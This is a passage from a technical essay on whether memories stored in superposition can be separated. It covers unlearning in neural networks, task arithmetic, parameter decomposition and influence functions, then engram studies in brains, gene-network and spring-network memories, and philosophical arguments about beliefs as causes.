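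CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five classes, such as kinds of tree. Removing one class lowered accuracy on the others in its group by only 0.80 percentage points on average, and hardly affected classes outside the group. Within the group, accuracy fell most on the classes most similar to the one removed.

The evidence that a part is sufficient for an ability is weaker. In a network that reconstructs faces, adding more of the part for glasses made glasses more prominent. But that network had already learned about glasses, so the result does not show that adding the part would give the ability to a network that lacked it.

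The method was less successful on a language model. Kwon and colleagues took a version of Llama-3.2-1B that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on invented facts and tried to remove a tenth of them. The model almost stopped reciting these facts. It scored 0.028 on a scale where 0 matches a model that never saw them and 1 matches the fine-tuned model, while the best rival method scored 0.095. The overall score, which also covers general usefulness and privacy, was 0.818, compared with 0.955 for the best method based on further training. Most of the gap comes from privacy, which measures how hard it is to tell from the model's outputs that it once saw the facts. The method scored 0.645 on privacy, compared with 0.955. Its great advantage is that it needs only about a thirtieth of the computation.

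### Parts that sum to the weights

The parts W_i add up to W on every direction that the inputs use, because the matrices S_i add up to the matrix that the pseudoinverse inverts. Kwon and colleagues present this additivity as the basis for removing any combination of memories by simple arithmetic. The parts would also add up to W if someone sorted the images into ten random groups, or if the weights were random, so additivity is not evidence that the network stored the concepts separately.

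The parts give each concept an additive share of one layer's net inputs when the inputs to that layer are fixed, but not an additive share of the network's output. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, both equal to 1, and two concepts each get half of each weight. For an input of 1, the output is 1 × 1 = 1. Subtracting one concept's halves leaves 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which reduces the output by 0.75. Subtracting both concepts' halves reduces it by 1, less than the 1.5 obtained by adding the separate reductions. The two concepts interact even without an activation function, and ReLU or softmax can add further interactions.

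Removing many classes together can still work well. Kwon and colleagues removed 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at a time from an image-recognition transformer. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on those classes and stayed high on the others. But accuracy is a coarse measure, because an image counts as forgotten whenever any wrong class gets the highest score. The scores themselves could still have large interactions.

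### Counting the initial weights as zero

Learning is a change in weights, so the derivation begins with ΔW, the final weights W minus the initial weights. Kwon and colleagues then replace ΔW with W, as if the initial weights had been zero. They argue that the random initial weights of a network trained from scratch contain no useful structure. That is plausible, though random weights still affect which solution training finds.

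The assumption is much harder to defend for the language model, whose weights before fine-tuning already contained everything it had learned from ordinary text. Using the real change made the results far worse. The overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446, and the measure of recited facts rose from 0.028 to 0.617.

Kwon and colleagues attribute this to dependence between the layers. If the aim is to restore the response from before fine-tuning, editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, which changes the correct edit for the next layer. With a target of zero in every layer, each layer's edit is independent of the others. Solving the layers in sequence might make the first approach work, but it would take much more computation.

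The method therefore silences the network's response to certain inputs but does not return the network to its state before it learned about them. Kwon and colleagues describe their result as identifying a functional part, not reconstructing learning. If a memory trace is defined as the lasting change that an experience leaves, an "AI engram" is not a memory trace. It can be useful for deletion, but it cannot show what a particular experience contributed.

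### Task arithmetic

In task arithmetic, which Ilharco and others introduced in 2023, researchers fine-tune a model on one task and subtract its original weights from the new ones. The difference is called a task vector. Adding it to a model's weights should give the model that skill, and subtracting it should take the skill away.

This requires two kinds of additivity. First, the change a task causes must be the same whatever else the model learns. The two identical delta-rule lessons break this condition. Subtracting one lesson's vector of 0.5 from the final weight of 0.75 leaves 0.25, but a unit trained only on the other lesson would have a weight of 0.5.

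Second, the output must respond almost linearly to the changes. In the network with two weights of 1, suppose one task adds 0.1 to the first weight and another adds 0.1 to the second. Each alone raises the output by 0.1, and together they raise it by 0.21, close to the sum of 0.2. If each task adds 1 instead, each alone raises the output by 1, but together they raise it by 3. Task arithmetic is therefore most reliable for small changes to a model that has already learned most of what it needs.

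Kwon and colleagues tested task arithmetic on the invented facts, where it scored 0.584 overall. It removed much of the memorised text but reduced the model's usefulness score to 0.678, compared with 0.926 for their own method. One likely reason is that the task vector came from a model fine-tuned only on the unwanted facts, while the model they were editing had learned all the facts together.

### Parameter decomposition

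Both of these methods need someone to supply examples of a concept or task. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find the parts of a network without such examples. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to split a network's weights into a sum of vectors, each with one entry for every weight in the network. Only a few of the vectors should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, one vector might contain the knowledge that the sky is blue, even if that knowledge is spread over neurons in several layers. Removing that vector should change the output only on inputs where the network uses that fact.

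Many sets of parts can have the same sum, just as many sets of pairs can produce the same matrix in a linear memory, so the other two conditions have to single out one set. Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew, including the 2022 toy model of superposition, where it found one vector for each feature. The method used gradients to estimate which vectors mattered for each input, so it could miss one whose effect had levelled off.

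The method was also slow and sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a replacement that works on somewhat larger models. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the newer method builds its parts from single outer products and learns to predict which of them are needed for each input. Local loss landscape decomposition also looks for directions in the weights, but fits them to the gradients from individual examples instead of the weights.

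The latest version removes parts in the most damaging combinations it can find. Parts that an input supposedly does not need should be removable in any combination, but random removals might miss the combinations that do harm. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the parts they found were interpretable, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. They also edited the model by hand, changing how it predicts emotions.

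This is a stricter test than removing one part at a time, and it handles redundancy better. If either of two parts is enough, as with the inputs to an OR unit, the method must keep at least one, but the choice between them is arbitrary. The effects of the parts need not add up to the output, even though the parts themselves add up to the weights. The parts are also not individual memories, since a vector that helps the model close brackets may be formed jointly by a vast number of training examples.

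### Influence functions and data models

Influence functions address the past experience directly. They estimate how some output f, such as the error on a test question, would change if the training data had not included a given example. Imagine a dial for each of the N training examples that sets how much it counts during training. The influence function is the slope of f with respect to that dial. For a model that has reached the minimum of its training error, the predicted effect of removing example i is:

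change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

The vector ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the example's error, ∇f is the gradient of the output, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the training error. Multiplying by H⁻¹ estimates how far the weights would move before the gradients from the remaining examples stopped them.

A data model makes the same kind of prediction without the slope. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a formula to the results:

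f(D) ≈ c + Σ τ_i, summed over every example i in the subset D

If this formula were exact for every subset, the numbers τ_i would be additive shares. Influence functions make the same linear assumption, including the Bayesian version in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025).

A simple model shows why a linear formula can be accurate for removing one training example but inaccurate for removing many. The model learns a single number by minimising its squared distance from 100 training values, 50 zeros and 50 ones, so it learns their mean, 0.5. The influence function predicts that removing one of the ones will lower this number by 0.5/100 = 0.005, and the true change is 0.5/99, or about 0.00505. For all 50 ones, the predictions add up to 0.25, but the true change is 0.5 because only zeros remain. The linear formula ignores the fact that each removal gives the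 remaining values more weight.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions similarly tend to underestimate the effect of removing training examples when a model has roughly as many parameters as examples, or more. This happens even in a classifier as simple as logistic regression. Their rescaled version is considerably more accurate and requires little extra computation.

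### How well the predictions match retraining

The usual test is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers remove random subsets of the data, retrain the model each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the method's predicted outputs and the actual ones. A score of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. The test favours linear methods because it rarely measures interactions between examples. If each removed subset contains 1% of the examples, any two particular examples are removed together only about once in 10,000 subsets, so an interaction between them rarely affects the result.

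*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculated the slope exactly by working backwards through every step of training. With 1% of the data removed, the score was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. The best earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than chance on the second. Predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the true effect curves away from the straight line.

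These scores depend on retraining with the same initial weights and the same order of examples. Ilyas and Engstrom chose this condition because ordinary retraining adds random variation that can't be predicted from the data. Their method therefore measures the data's influence on one particular model. For each output to be explained, it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

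Long training runs are much harder. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In a 30,518-step run of a model with 86 million parameters, the quantity MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth made the scores finite but almost useless, at 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. In a model with 152 million parameters, the score was between 0.86 and 0.99 over windows of 100 steps.

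The scores of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training method, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. How much one block mattered thus depended largely on the particular run. Broader patterns did repeat, such as which kinds of text contained the most influential blocks.

Some attribution errors arise because earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, while most large models train with AdamW, which rescales each update using averages of past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a formula for AdamW and tested both formulas by leaving one example out of one training step. The table gives the rank correlation between each formula's estimates and the true effect.

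| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Small image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The correct formula helps in every case, but it still fails when the learning rate is high. Each step then moves the weights further, which makes the linear approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over later steps. Deng and colleagues found that examples from late in training are easier to assess because fewer steps follow them.

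### Groups that differ from the sum of their members

People often want to know the influence of a group of examples, such as everything from one author. The standard estimate adds up the influences of the members, which assumes that they do not interact. Near-duplicates violate this assumption because either can stand in for the other, like the inputs to an OR unit.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in the group:

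change in f ≈ sum of individual influences + (1/2N²) Σ u_iᵀ H_f u_j

The vector u_i is H⁻¹∇ℓ_i, the direction in which removing example i would move the weights, and H_f is the curvature of the output f. When f measures error, the term is typically positive for two similar examples with the same label, meaning the examples are redundant. It is typically negative for similar examples with different labels, which are complementary because together they indicate where the classifier's boundary should go.

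Heo and colleagues tested this on groups of similar examples, where the simple sum should do worst. The interaction term improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six combinations of model and data, by up to 0.67. They also used it to choose 13,534 examples, 5% of a large pool, for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 63.0 with randomly chosen examples, 57.3 with the examples that had the best individual influences, and 66.9 with examples chosen using the interaction term. The individually best examples did worse than random ones probably because so many of them taught the model the same thing.

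A sum can also hide differences within a group. Two examples with influences of +5 and −5 have the same total as two with no influence. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation as half the variance of the members' scores, and found that the standard estimate tends to be less accurate for groups where it is higher. They improved the predictions by dividing each group into clusters and adjusting the weight of each cluster. However, they judged accuracy against a mathematical substitute for retraining that keeps the new model close to the old one, not against actual retraining.

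The training data for Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models included worked examples, simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal instructions and short pieces of code. The test problems combined operations in an order that did not appear in the training data. Worked examples were heavily over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a later stage of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks, and 126 when they removed the simple facts. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to set out an answer.

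## Distributed memory in brains, gene networks and materials

Kwon and colleagues took the criteria for their "AI engram", such as necessity and sufficiency, from experiments on living brains. Those experiments can identify cells that a memory depends on, but they can't show whether the memory has connections of its own. Simulated gene networks and elastic materials are simpler systems that store several items, and researchers can inspect every connection in them.

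### Finding the cells of a memory

The psychologist Karl Lashley looked for the engram by damaging the cortex of rats that had learned to solve mazes. According to *Synaptic Clustering and Memory Formation*, the lesions impaired memory wherever he made them, and Lashley concluded that the engram is spread throughout the brain. This is evidence of extension but not of superposition, because each memory could be spread across its own separate set of cells.

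Researchers can now label the cells that are active during one experience. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* explains the usual method. Strongly active neurons switch on certain genes, such as c-fos. Researchers use this response to make the neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, and a drug limits the labelling to a chosen period. They can then use light to activate or silence the labelled cells, depending on the protein.

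Much of this work concerns the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists the main results. When researchers reactivated cells labelled during fear training, mice recalled the fear, and silencing such cells during a memory test made the mice show less fear. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, also describe how to create a false memory. Researchers label the cells active in a safe place and reactivate them while the mouse receives shocks elsewhere. The mouse later fears the safe place.

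An experiment in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* shows that the light alone does not cause the fear. Mice that received shocks at 17 days old had forgotten them by day 63, but they froze when light activated the cells labelled on the day of the shocks. Mice that had visited the same place without shocks had as many labelled cells, but the light did not make them freeze.

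Activating these cells is enough to trigger recall only when the rest of the brain is in place. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* suggests that the dentate cells may work by activating neurons in the amygdala that store the link between the place and the shock. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports that cells in other regions can also trigger recall, though those in the hippocampal region CA1 and the prefrontal cortex respond better to 4 flashes of light per second than to the 20 that work in the dentate gyrus. If several groups of cells can each trigger the same memory, a reactivation test would attribute the whole memory to each group, just as it would attribute the whole output of an OR unit to each input.

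### Shared cells and shared synapses

Two memories can share few cells even if almost every cell helps store several memories. Suppose each memory uses a random 5% of the cells in a region. Any two memories then share only 5% of their cells on average. But if the region stores 100 memories, each cell belongs to an average of five, and only about 0.6% of a given memory's cells belong to no other memory.

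Overlap in real brains is not always random. According to *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram*, memories formed within a few hours of each other use overlapping groups of cells in the hippocampus and amygdala. *The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus* reports that, in mice that explored two places seven days apart, silencing part of the prefrontal cortex during the second visit raised the overlap in CA1 above chance. Silencing it did not change the overlap in the dentate gyrus or in CA3, another part of the hippocampus.

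Silencing the cells that two memories share can stop one memory from triggering the other while leaving both intact. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* takes this as support for the idea that memories in the same cells use different synapses, the connections between neurons. That is plausible, but each memory might instead have enough other cells to be recalled without the shared ones.

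A group of cells can be necessary and sufficient for recalling a memory and still share synapses with other memories. Suppose memory A uses cells 1, 2 and 3, memory B uses cells 2, 3 and 4, and both experiences strengthened the synapse from cell 2 to cell 3. Activating cells 1, 2 and 3 brings back A, and silencing them prevents its recall. Both results would be the same if B had never strengthened that synapse. Separating the memories would require removing what A added to the synapse while leaving what B added, but the usual labels mark whole cells.

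*What is memory?* reports a clear consensus that engrams are stored in specific groups of synapses. In *Arc-driven mGRASP highlights CA1 to CA3 synaptic engrams*, Murthy, Somatakis and colleagues (2023) marked the synapses where two engram cells meet by putting one half of a fluorescent protein in the sending cells and the other half in the receiving cells. This method shows where a synapse is, but not how much of its strength came from one experience.

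### Sparse coding in the human hippocampus

In a sparse distributed code, each memory uses a small fraction of the cells and each cell serves a small fraction of the memories. Two memories therefore tend to share few cells, which reduces crosstalk between them, as orthogonal keys do in a linear memory. John Wixted and colleagues reported evidence of such a code in the human hippocampus in 2014.

In *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025) looked for it again in another group's recordings from 55 epilepsy patients, who had studied a set of pictures and then had to distinguish them from new ones. If the code is sparse, a few cells should respond very strongly to a few of the old pictures, while the average response hardly changes. Tallman and colleagues therefore compared the skewness of the responses, which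 is higher when a few values lie far above the rest.

| Pictures shown in the test | Hippocampus (736 cells) | Amygdala (1,038 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| New | 3.05 | 3.28 |
| All old | 4.17 | 3.00 |
| Old and remembered | 4.82 | 2.94 |
| Old and forgotten | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| Old, where the cell's firing had risen at first viewing | 6.79 | 3.27 |

In the hippocampus, the difference between all old pictures and new ones was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.07), and its contrast with the amygdala was barely significant (p = 0.049). The evidence is stronger for remembered pictures (p = 0.036) and for pictures that the cell had responded to with increased firing at first viewing (p = 0.004). Removing the highest 0.25% of responses eliminated the visible difference between old and new pictures, as expected if the code is sparse.

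Tallman and colleagues overstate their findings when they present them as a rebuttal of the view that human memories use overlapping groups of cells. Sparse groups can still overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that their results cannot rule this out. They pooled the responses of many cells to many pictures, which does not show how many memories each cell serves. *When shared concept cells support associations* notes that a single human neuron can respond to several related places, and models how such shared cells might link associated memories. A brain could use a sparse code to keep most memories apart and use extra overlap to link a few.

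### Gene networks that store past forms

Genes influence one another, since the product of one gene can raise or lower the activity of another. In *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (2014), Richard Watson and others modelled how natural selection shapes these links. An independent test, *Reimplementation of "The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and Developmental Memory"*, gives the rule by which an embryo develops:

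P(t + 1) = P(t) + tanh(B P(t)) − 0.2 P(t)

The vector P lists the activity of each gene, and the matrix B contains the regulatory links. The tanh function limits how strongly a gene can respond, and the last term represents the decay of gene products. The adult phenotype (the organism's set of traits) is the value of P after several steps.

In one experiment, the organism had eight traits, and the pattern of traits that the environment favoured changed every 2,000 generations for 800,000 generations. Mutations altered both the embryo and the links between genes, and selection kept those that brought the adult closer to the current target. The links that evolved resembled those produced by Hebb's rule, because selection strengthens links between genes that are active together in successful organisms. For example, if the environment favours organisms in which genes 1 and 2 are both active,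 a mutation that makes gene 1 activate gene 2 is an advantage. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) compares the result to a Hopfield network, because one set of links can store several past phenotypes and recall each separately.

According to the reimplementation, a linear version of development tends to average the past phenotypes instead. Suppose the links store phenotypes A = (1, 1, 1, 1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1) as a sum of outer products divided by 4, and the embryo is (1, 1, 1, 0). The embryo matches A three times as well as B, so linear development produces 0.75A + 0.25B = (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5). Repeating the step leaves this blend unchanged. If each gene instead takes the sign of its net input, the result is (1, 1, 1, 1), which is A.

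The table shows the value of the second trait when the links contain both memory traces, only one, or neither.

| Traces in the links | Linear development | Development with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A only | 0.75 | 1 |
| B only | −0.25 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the linear version, A always contributes 0.75 and B always −0.25. The threshold removes B's crosstalk, so B's trace has no effect if A's is present, but it determines the trait if A's is absent. The interaction between the traces is 1 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 1, so they no longer have additive shares.

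The network can also produce phenotypes that no past environment favoured. If the past phenotypes consist of interchangeable parts, random embryos may develop into new combinations of those parts.

A larger experiment used 1,764-pixel portraits of Charles Darwin and Donald Hebb as the target phenotypes, and a few pixels of either portrait were enough to recover the rest. But recall can be fragile. When the reimplementation shifted Hebb's portrait sideways by two pixels, random embryos usually developed into Darwin's portrait, and the rare portraits of Hebb were noisy.

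*Phenotypes to remember* (Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues, 2020) models a gene network in which, as in real organisms, gene products cannot have negative concentrations and an embryo must develop into the right adult and then remain stable. Developmental pathways conflict when one requires a gene to activate another and a second requires it to repress that same gene. The network could store between 2.4 and 5.9 more pathways for every 100 genes added. This number grew fastest when each phenotype used few genes, because the patterns then overlapped less.

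All of this evidence comes from simulations. Szilágyi and colleagues mention a butterfly whose extinct colour pattern can be reconstructed from wild-caught relatives, as a developmental memory might allow. However, the relatives may still carry the gene variants for that pattern, so the example does not show that a single network stores several patterns.

### Springs that learn several shapes

A network of springs can also store memories, as shapes that it returns to after a disturbance. In *Continual Learning of Multiple Memories in Mechanical Networks*, Stern, Pinson and Murugan (2020) simulated a material that learns by being held in one shape after another. While the material is held in a shape, elastic rods grow between nearby particles, at lengths that leave the rods relaxed in that shape and strained in others. Each rod therefore belongs to one memory, but the rods for every memory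 pull on the same particles.

Whether the memories survive depends on how a rod's energy grows with its strain s, the difference between its actual and relaxed lengths. The energy is roughly proportional to s^ξ. A linear spring has ξ = 2 and pulls harder the further it stretches, but if ξ is less than 1, the pull weakens as the rod stretches.

A particle on a line is attached to two springs. One spring is relaxed when the particle is at 0, and the other when it is at 1. The table gives the springs' total energy at three positions of the particle.

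| Spring | Energy at 0 | Energy at 0.5 | Energy at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 2 (linear) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ξ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ξ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The particle settles where the energy is lowest. Linear springs bring it to 0.5, a blend of the two memories that matches neither. With ξ = 0.5, both 0 and 1 are stable, and the particle goes to the nearer one. If it moves from 0 to 0.01, the nearby spring pulls it back about ten times as hard as the distant spring pulls it away.

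Stern and colleagues found the same difference in networks of particles in two dimensions. Linear springs grown for one shape destabilised the other, while springs with ξ = 0.5 preserved both. A designer who knows all the shapes in advance can still make linear springs hold several, by choosing lengths and stiffnesses that balance the forces in every shape. A material that learns one shape at a time cannot do this, because it has no information about past or future shapes. Stern and colleagues argue that any learning rule with this limitation needs springs with ξ of at most 1.

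They relate this to a statistical method that finds sparse solutions by penalising the sum of |s|^ξ. When ξ is at most 1, the penalty favours solutions in which some values are exactly zero. In a nonlinear network of 100 particles that had learned two shapes, about half of the springs were almost relaxed in either shape, and the rest were heavily strained. In a designed network of linear springs, every spring was strained. The nonlinear network thus stores the information about each shape in a subset of its springs.

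This separation works only for memories that are different enough. Stern and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 handwritten zeros and 5,000 ones, treating the brightness of each of 400 pixels as the position of a particle. With nonlinear springs (ξ = 0.5), new examples settled into either a standard zero or a standard one, but with linear springs every example settled into a different, unrecognisable state. The nonlinear springs kept the zeros apart from the ones but merged the images of each digit, so no training image had its own stable state.

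Nonlinearity can therefore protect memories from crosstalk, but it also makes each memory's contribution harder to measure separately. In the linear example with two springs, the particle's position is the average of 0 and 1, and each spring has half the weight. In the nonlinear case with ξ = 0.5 and the particle at 0, removing the spring for 1 changes nothing, while removing the spring for 0 moves the particle to 1. Memories also interact when the network is nearly full. In one simulation with 100 particles, the learned shapes stayed stable until there were 12 or 13 of them, and then all failed at about the same point. If the thirteenth shape causes the collapse, leaving out any one of the other twelve might also have prevented it, so the collapse cannot be divided into a separate share for each shape.

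## Whether one belief or one past event can be singled out as a cause

Philosophers have argued that items stored in superposition cannot be separate causes. One argument, from 1990, is that no single belief could be what made a person act. Another, from 2016, is that if the brain blends its memory traces, the leading theory of what it is to remember an event must be wrong.

### Beliefs as separate causes

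Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, then eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist, is true. Beliefs would be no more real than witches or phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning objects gave off. They did not argue that memory does work this way, and they expected some readers to take the result as a reason to reject the networks rather than beliefs.

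To reach this conclusion, Ramsey and colleagues had to show that nothing in the network is similar enough to a belief to be identified with one, and they accepted that this is a judgement call. Showing that common sense is wrong about beliefs would not be enough, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets.

On their account, the common-sense view is that beliefs have content, cause actions and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete. They call this combination propositional modularity. Discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, notes that this is not strictly possible, since someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having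 unplugged something. But Egan accepts that the common-sense view includes something close to discreteness.

Discreteness also means that a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose a butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. Either fact would have been enough to reach that conclusion. We ordinarily assume that Clouseau may have used the fact about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and that there is usually a right answer about which he used.

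Egan sets out the argument against beliefs in four steps, which in simpler terms are:

1. The network has no separate part that represents any one proposition.
2. Therefore, the representation of one proposition cannot play a causal role in what the network does.
3. Common sense says that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. Therefore, if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, common sense psychology is false.

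Ramsey and colleagues limited the argument to networks that spread their information widely over the weights, have hidden units with no obvious meaning, and are proposed as alternatives to other psychological theories. The argument does not apply to a network that merely describes how the brain implements a more traditional memory, with a separate symbol for each belief.

### Networks A and B

They built two small networks to illustrate the argument. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, joined by 68 weights. An input consists of eight digits for an animal and eight for a property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two propositions that were not in the training set, "Cats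 have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

Network B learned the same 16 propositions as Network A and one more, "Fish have eggs". Adding this fact to a semantic network would create a node and a few links and change nothing else. Many of Network B's weights differ from Network A's, and no particular difference corresponds to the fact about fish. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether one stored proposition played a causal role in an answer.

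The comparison doesn't clearly show what the seventeenth proposition adds, because even two networks trained on the same 16 propositions will usually have different weights throughout if they start from different random values. It would be better to train the finished Network A further. This would probably still change many weights, but the changes would at least be due to the new proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues also concluded that people who share a belief need not form a kind in connectionist theory. We ordinarily group together everyone who believes that dogs have fur and generalise about them, but countless different networks could store this fact, and their weights need not have anything in common that such a theory could describe. Ramsey later conceded part of this argument and revised it.

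Ramsey and colleagues considered several things in the network that a belief might be. "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern of activation in the four hidden units, and that pattern could be the belief. They objected that beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time. A belief might instead be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Dispositions do last, but the same weights produce all of them, so they could not see how one disposition could be active in a particular inference while another was idle. They conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if somebody found a hidden code with a separate state for each proposition.

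### Removing one representation from a shared store

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel offered a counterexample in 1994. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is distributed. Ramsey replied that no part of their model is truly both distributed and causally discrete.

Even if this reply works for their particular model, it does not hold for superposed storage in general. A pair stored in a linear memory is distributed, because it can change every weight, but it is also discrete, because one can subtract it and leave the other pairs in place.

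Egan objects to an earlier part of the argument. Step 2 follows from step 1 only if a representation needs a separate part of the network in order to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for this. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease even if the gene's chemical structure has no special significance in biochemistry. The example is poor, because the mutation changes a single letter of DNA at a known position. The general point is still right, since a cause described at one level can consist of an untidy collection of parts at another. But the gene has its own stretch of DNA, while a superposed belief has no weights of its own. The analogy therefore helps with the problem that beliefs are spread out, but not with the harder problem that they share the same weights.

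### Clouseau with two weights

A small linear memory shows how much of the argument depends on shared weights. Suppose Clouseau's memory has two input units and one output unit, which signals that the butler is lying. The input (1, 1) represents the hotel, and (1, −1) represents the train. Learning that the hotel is closed adds (0.5, 0.5) to the weights, and learning that the train is out of service adds (0.5, −0.5). The final weights are (1, 0), and each fact has changed both weights.

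| What comes up | From the hotel trace | From the train trace | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The train | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When only the hotel or only the train comes up, the trace for the other contributes nothing. These are the distinctions people ordinarily make about Clouseau, and they hold even in a memory whose traces are completely superposed. Step 2 therefore doesn't follow from superposition alone. Network A's answers can't be divided up this way because its nonlinear hidden layer introduces interactions, not because its storage is shared.

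Ramsey and colleagues could reply that the two traces are only entries in a record, because storing a single fact with the pattern (1, 0) would produce the same weights. A second inspector might have learned only that the butler's alibi is false, and have a memory that links this fact to anything in the alibi. This inspector's weights would also be (1, 0), so the two inspectors would respond identically to every clue. If beliefs are present states with their own causal powers, nothing in the present weights makes it true that one inspector has two beliefs and the other has one.

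The same difficulty arises when we ask what would happen if Clouseau lost a belief. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) removes the response to the hotel and leaves the response to the train at 1. Changing them to (0, 0) removes both responses. Someone who knows what Clouseau learned would choose the first change. Without that history, the question "What if Clouseau had not believed that the hotel was closed?" has several answers.

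I think this is the best case for the 1990 argument, and it is stronger than a complaint that the weights are hard to read.

A defender of beliefs could answer that a person's history helps determine which beliefs they have, just as a banknote's history determines whether it is genuine. But a perfect forgery can buy the same things as a genuine note, so a different history would not give Clouseau's beliefs any causal power that the second inspector's beliefs lack.

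### Which belief was in use

When people explain an action by one desire rather than another, they make a claim about which process took place, and this can't be read off from each desire's share of the influence or from the difference made by removing it. In another example from Ramsey and colleagues, Alice goes to the office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would have been enough. The desires are like the inputs to an OR unit, so removing either one alone changes nothing, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Yet common sense allows that only the desire to see the assistant was at work that day.

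One belief could be singled out as a cause in the network's activity even if the weights have no separate parts. Suppose that Clouseau's network first produces a pattern that represents the closed hotel, that this pattern leads to the conclusion about the butler, and that the pattern for the train never occurs. An experimenter could block the hotel pattern partway through and see whether the network still reached the conclusion at that moment. Egan notes that beliefs in use and beliefs held in reserve need not have the same explanation. Current activity could explain beliefs in use, while connection strengths and learning history explain beliefs held in reserve. Activation patterns do not last, but this is an objection only to treating them as beliefs held in reserve.

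Network A could not show any of this, because it never infers one proposition from another. It classifies each sentence as true or false in a single pass. Larger trained networks sometimes go through identifiable intermediate steps, such as the sum 14 that a language model computes when getting from August to February. If human inference also has such steps, the question "which belief did Clouseau use?" can have a definite answer. If a person went from all the clues to the conclusion in one nonlinear step, there might be no answer, and the argument would succeed for that case.

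### The causal theory of memory

It seems natural to explain remembering by its causes. In *Beyond the causal theory?*, Michaelian and Robins give the example of a person who can recall a recent dinner with a friend because they experienced it. In 1966, C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher developed this idea into a theory that came to dominate the philosophy of memory.

Langland-Hassan (2022), in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, summarises its basic conditions. To remember an event, a person must:

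- represent the event with reasonable accuracy;
- have observed it; and
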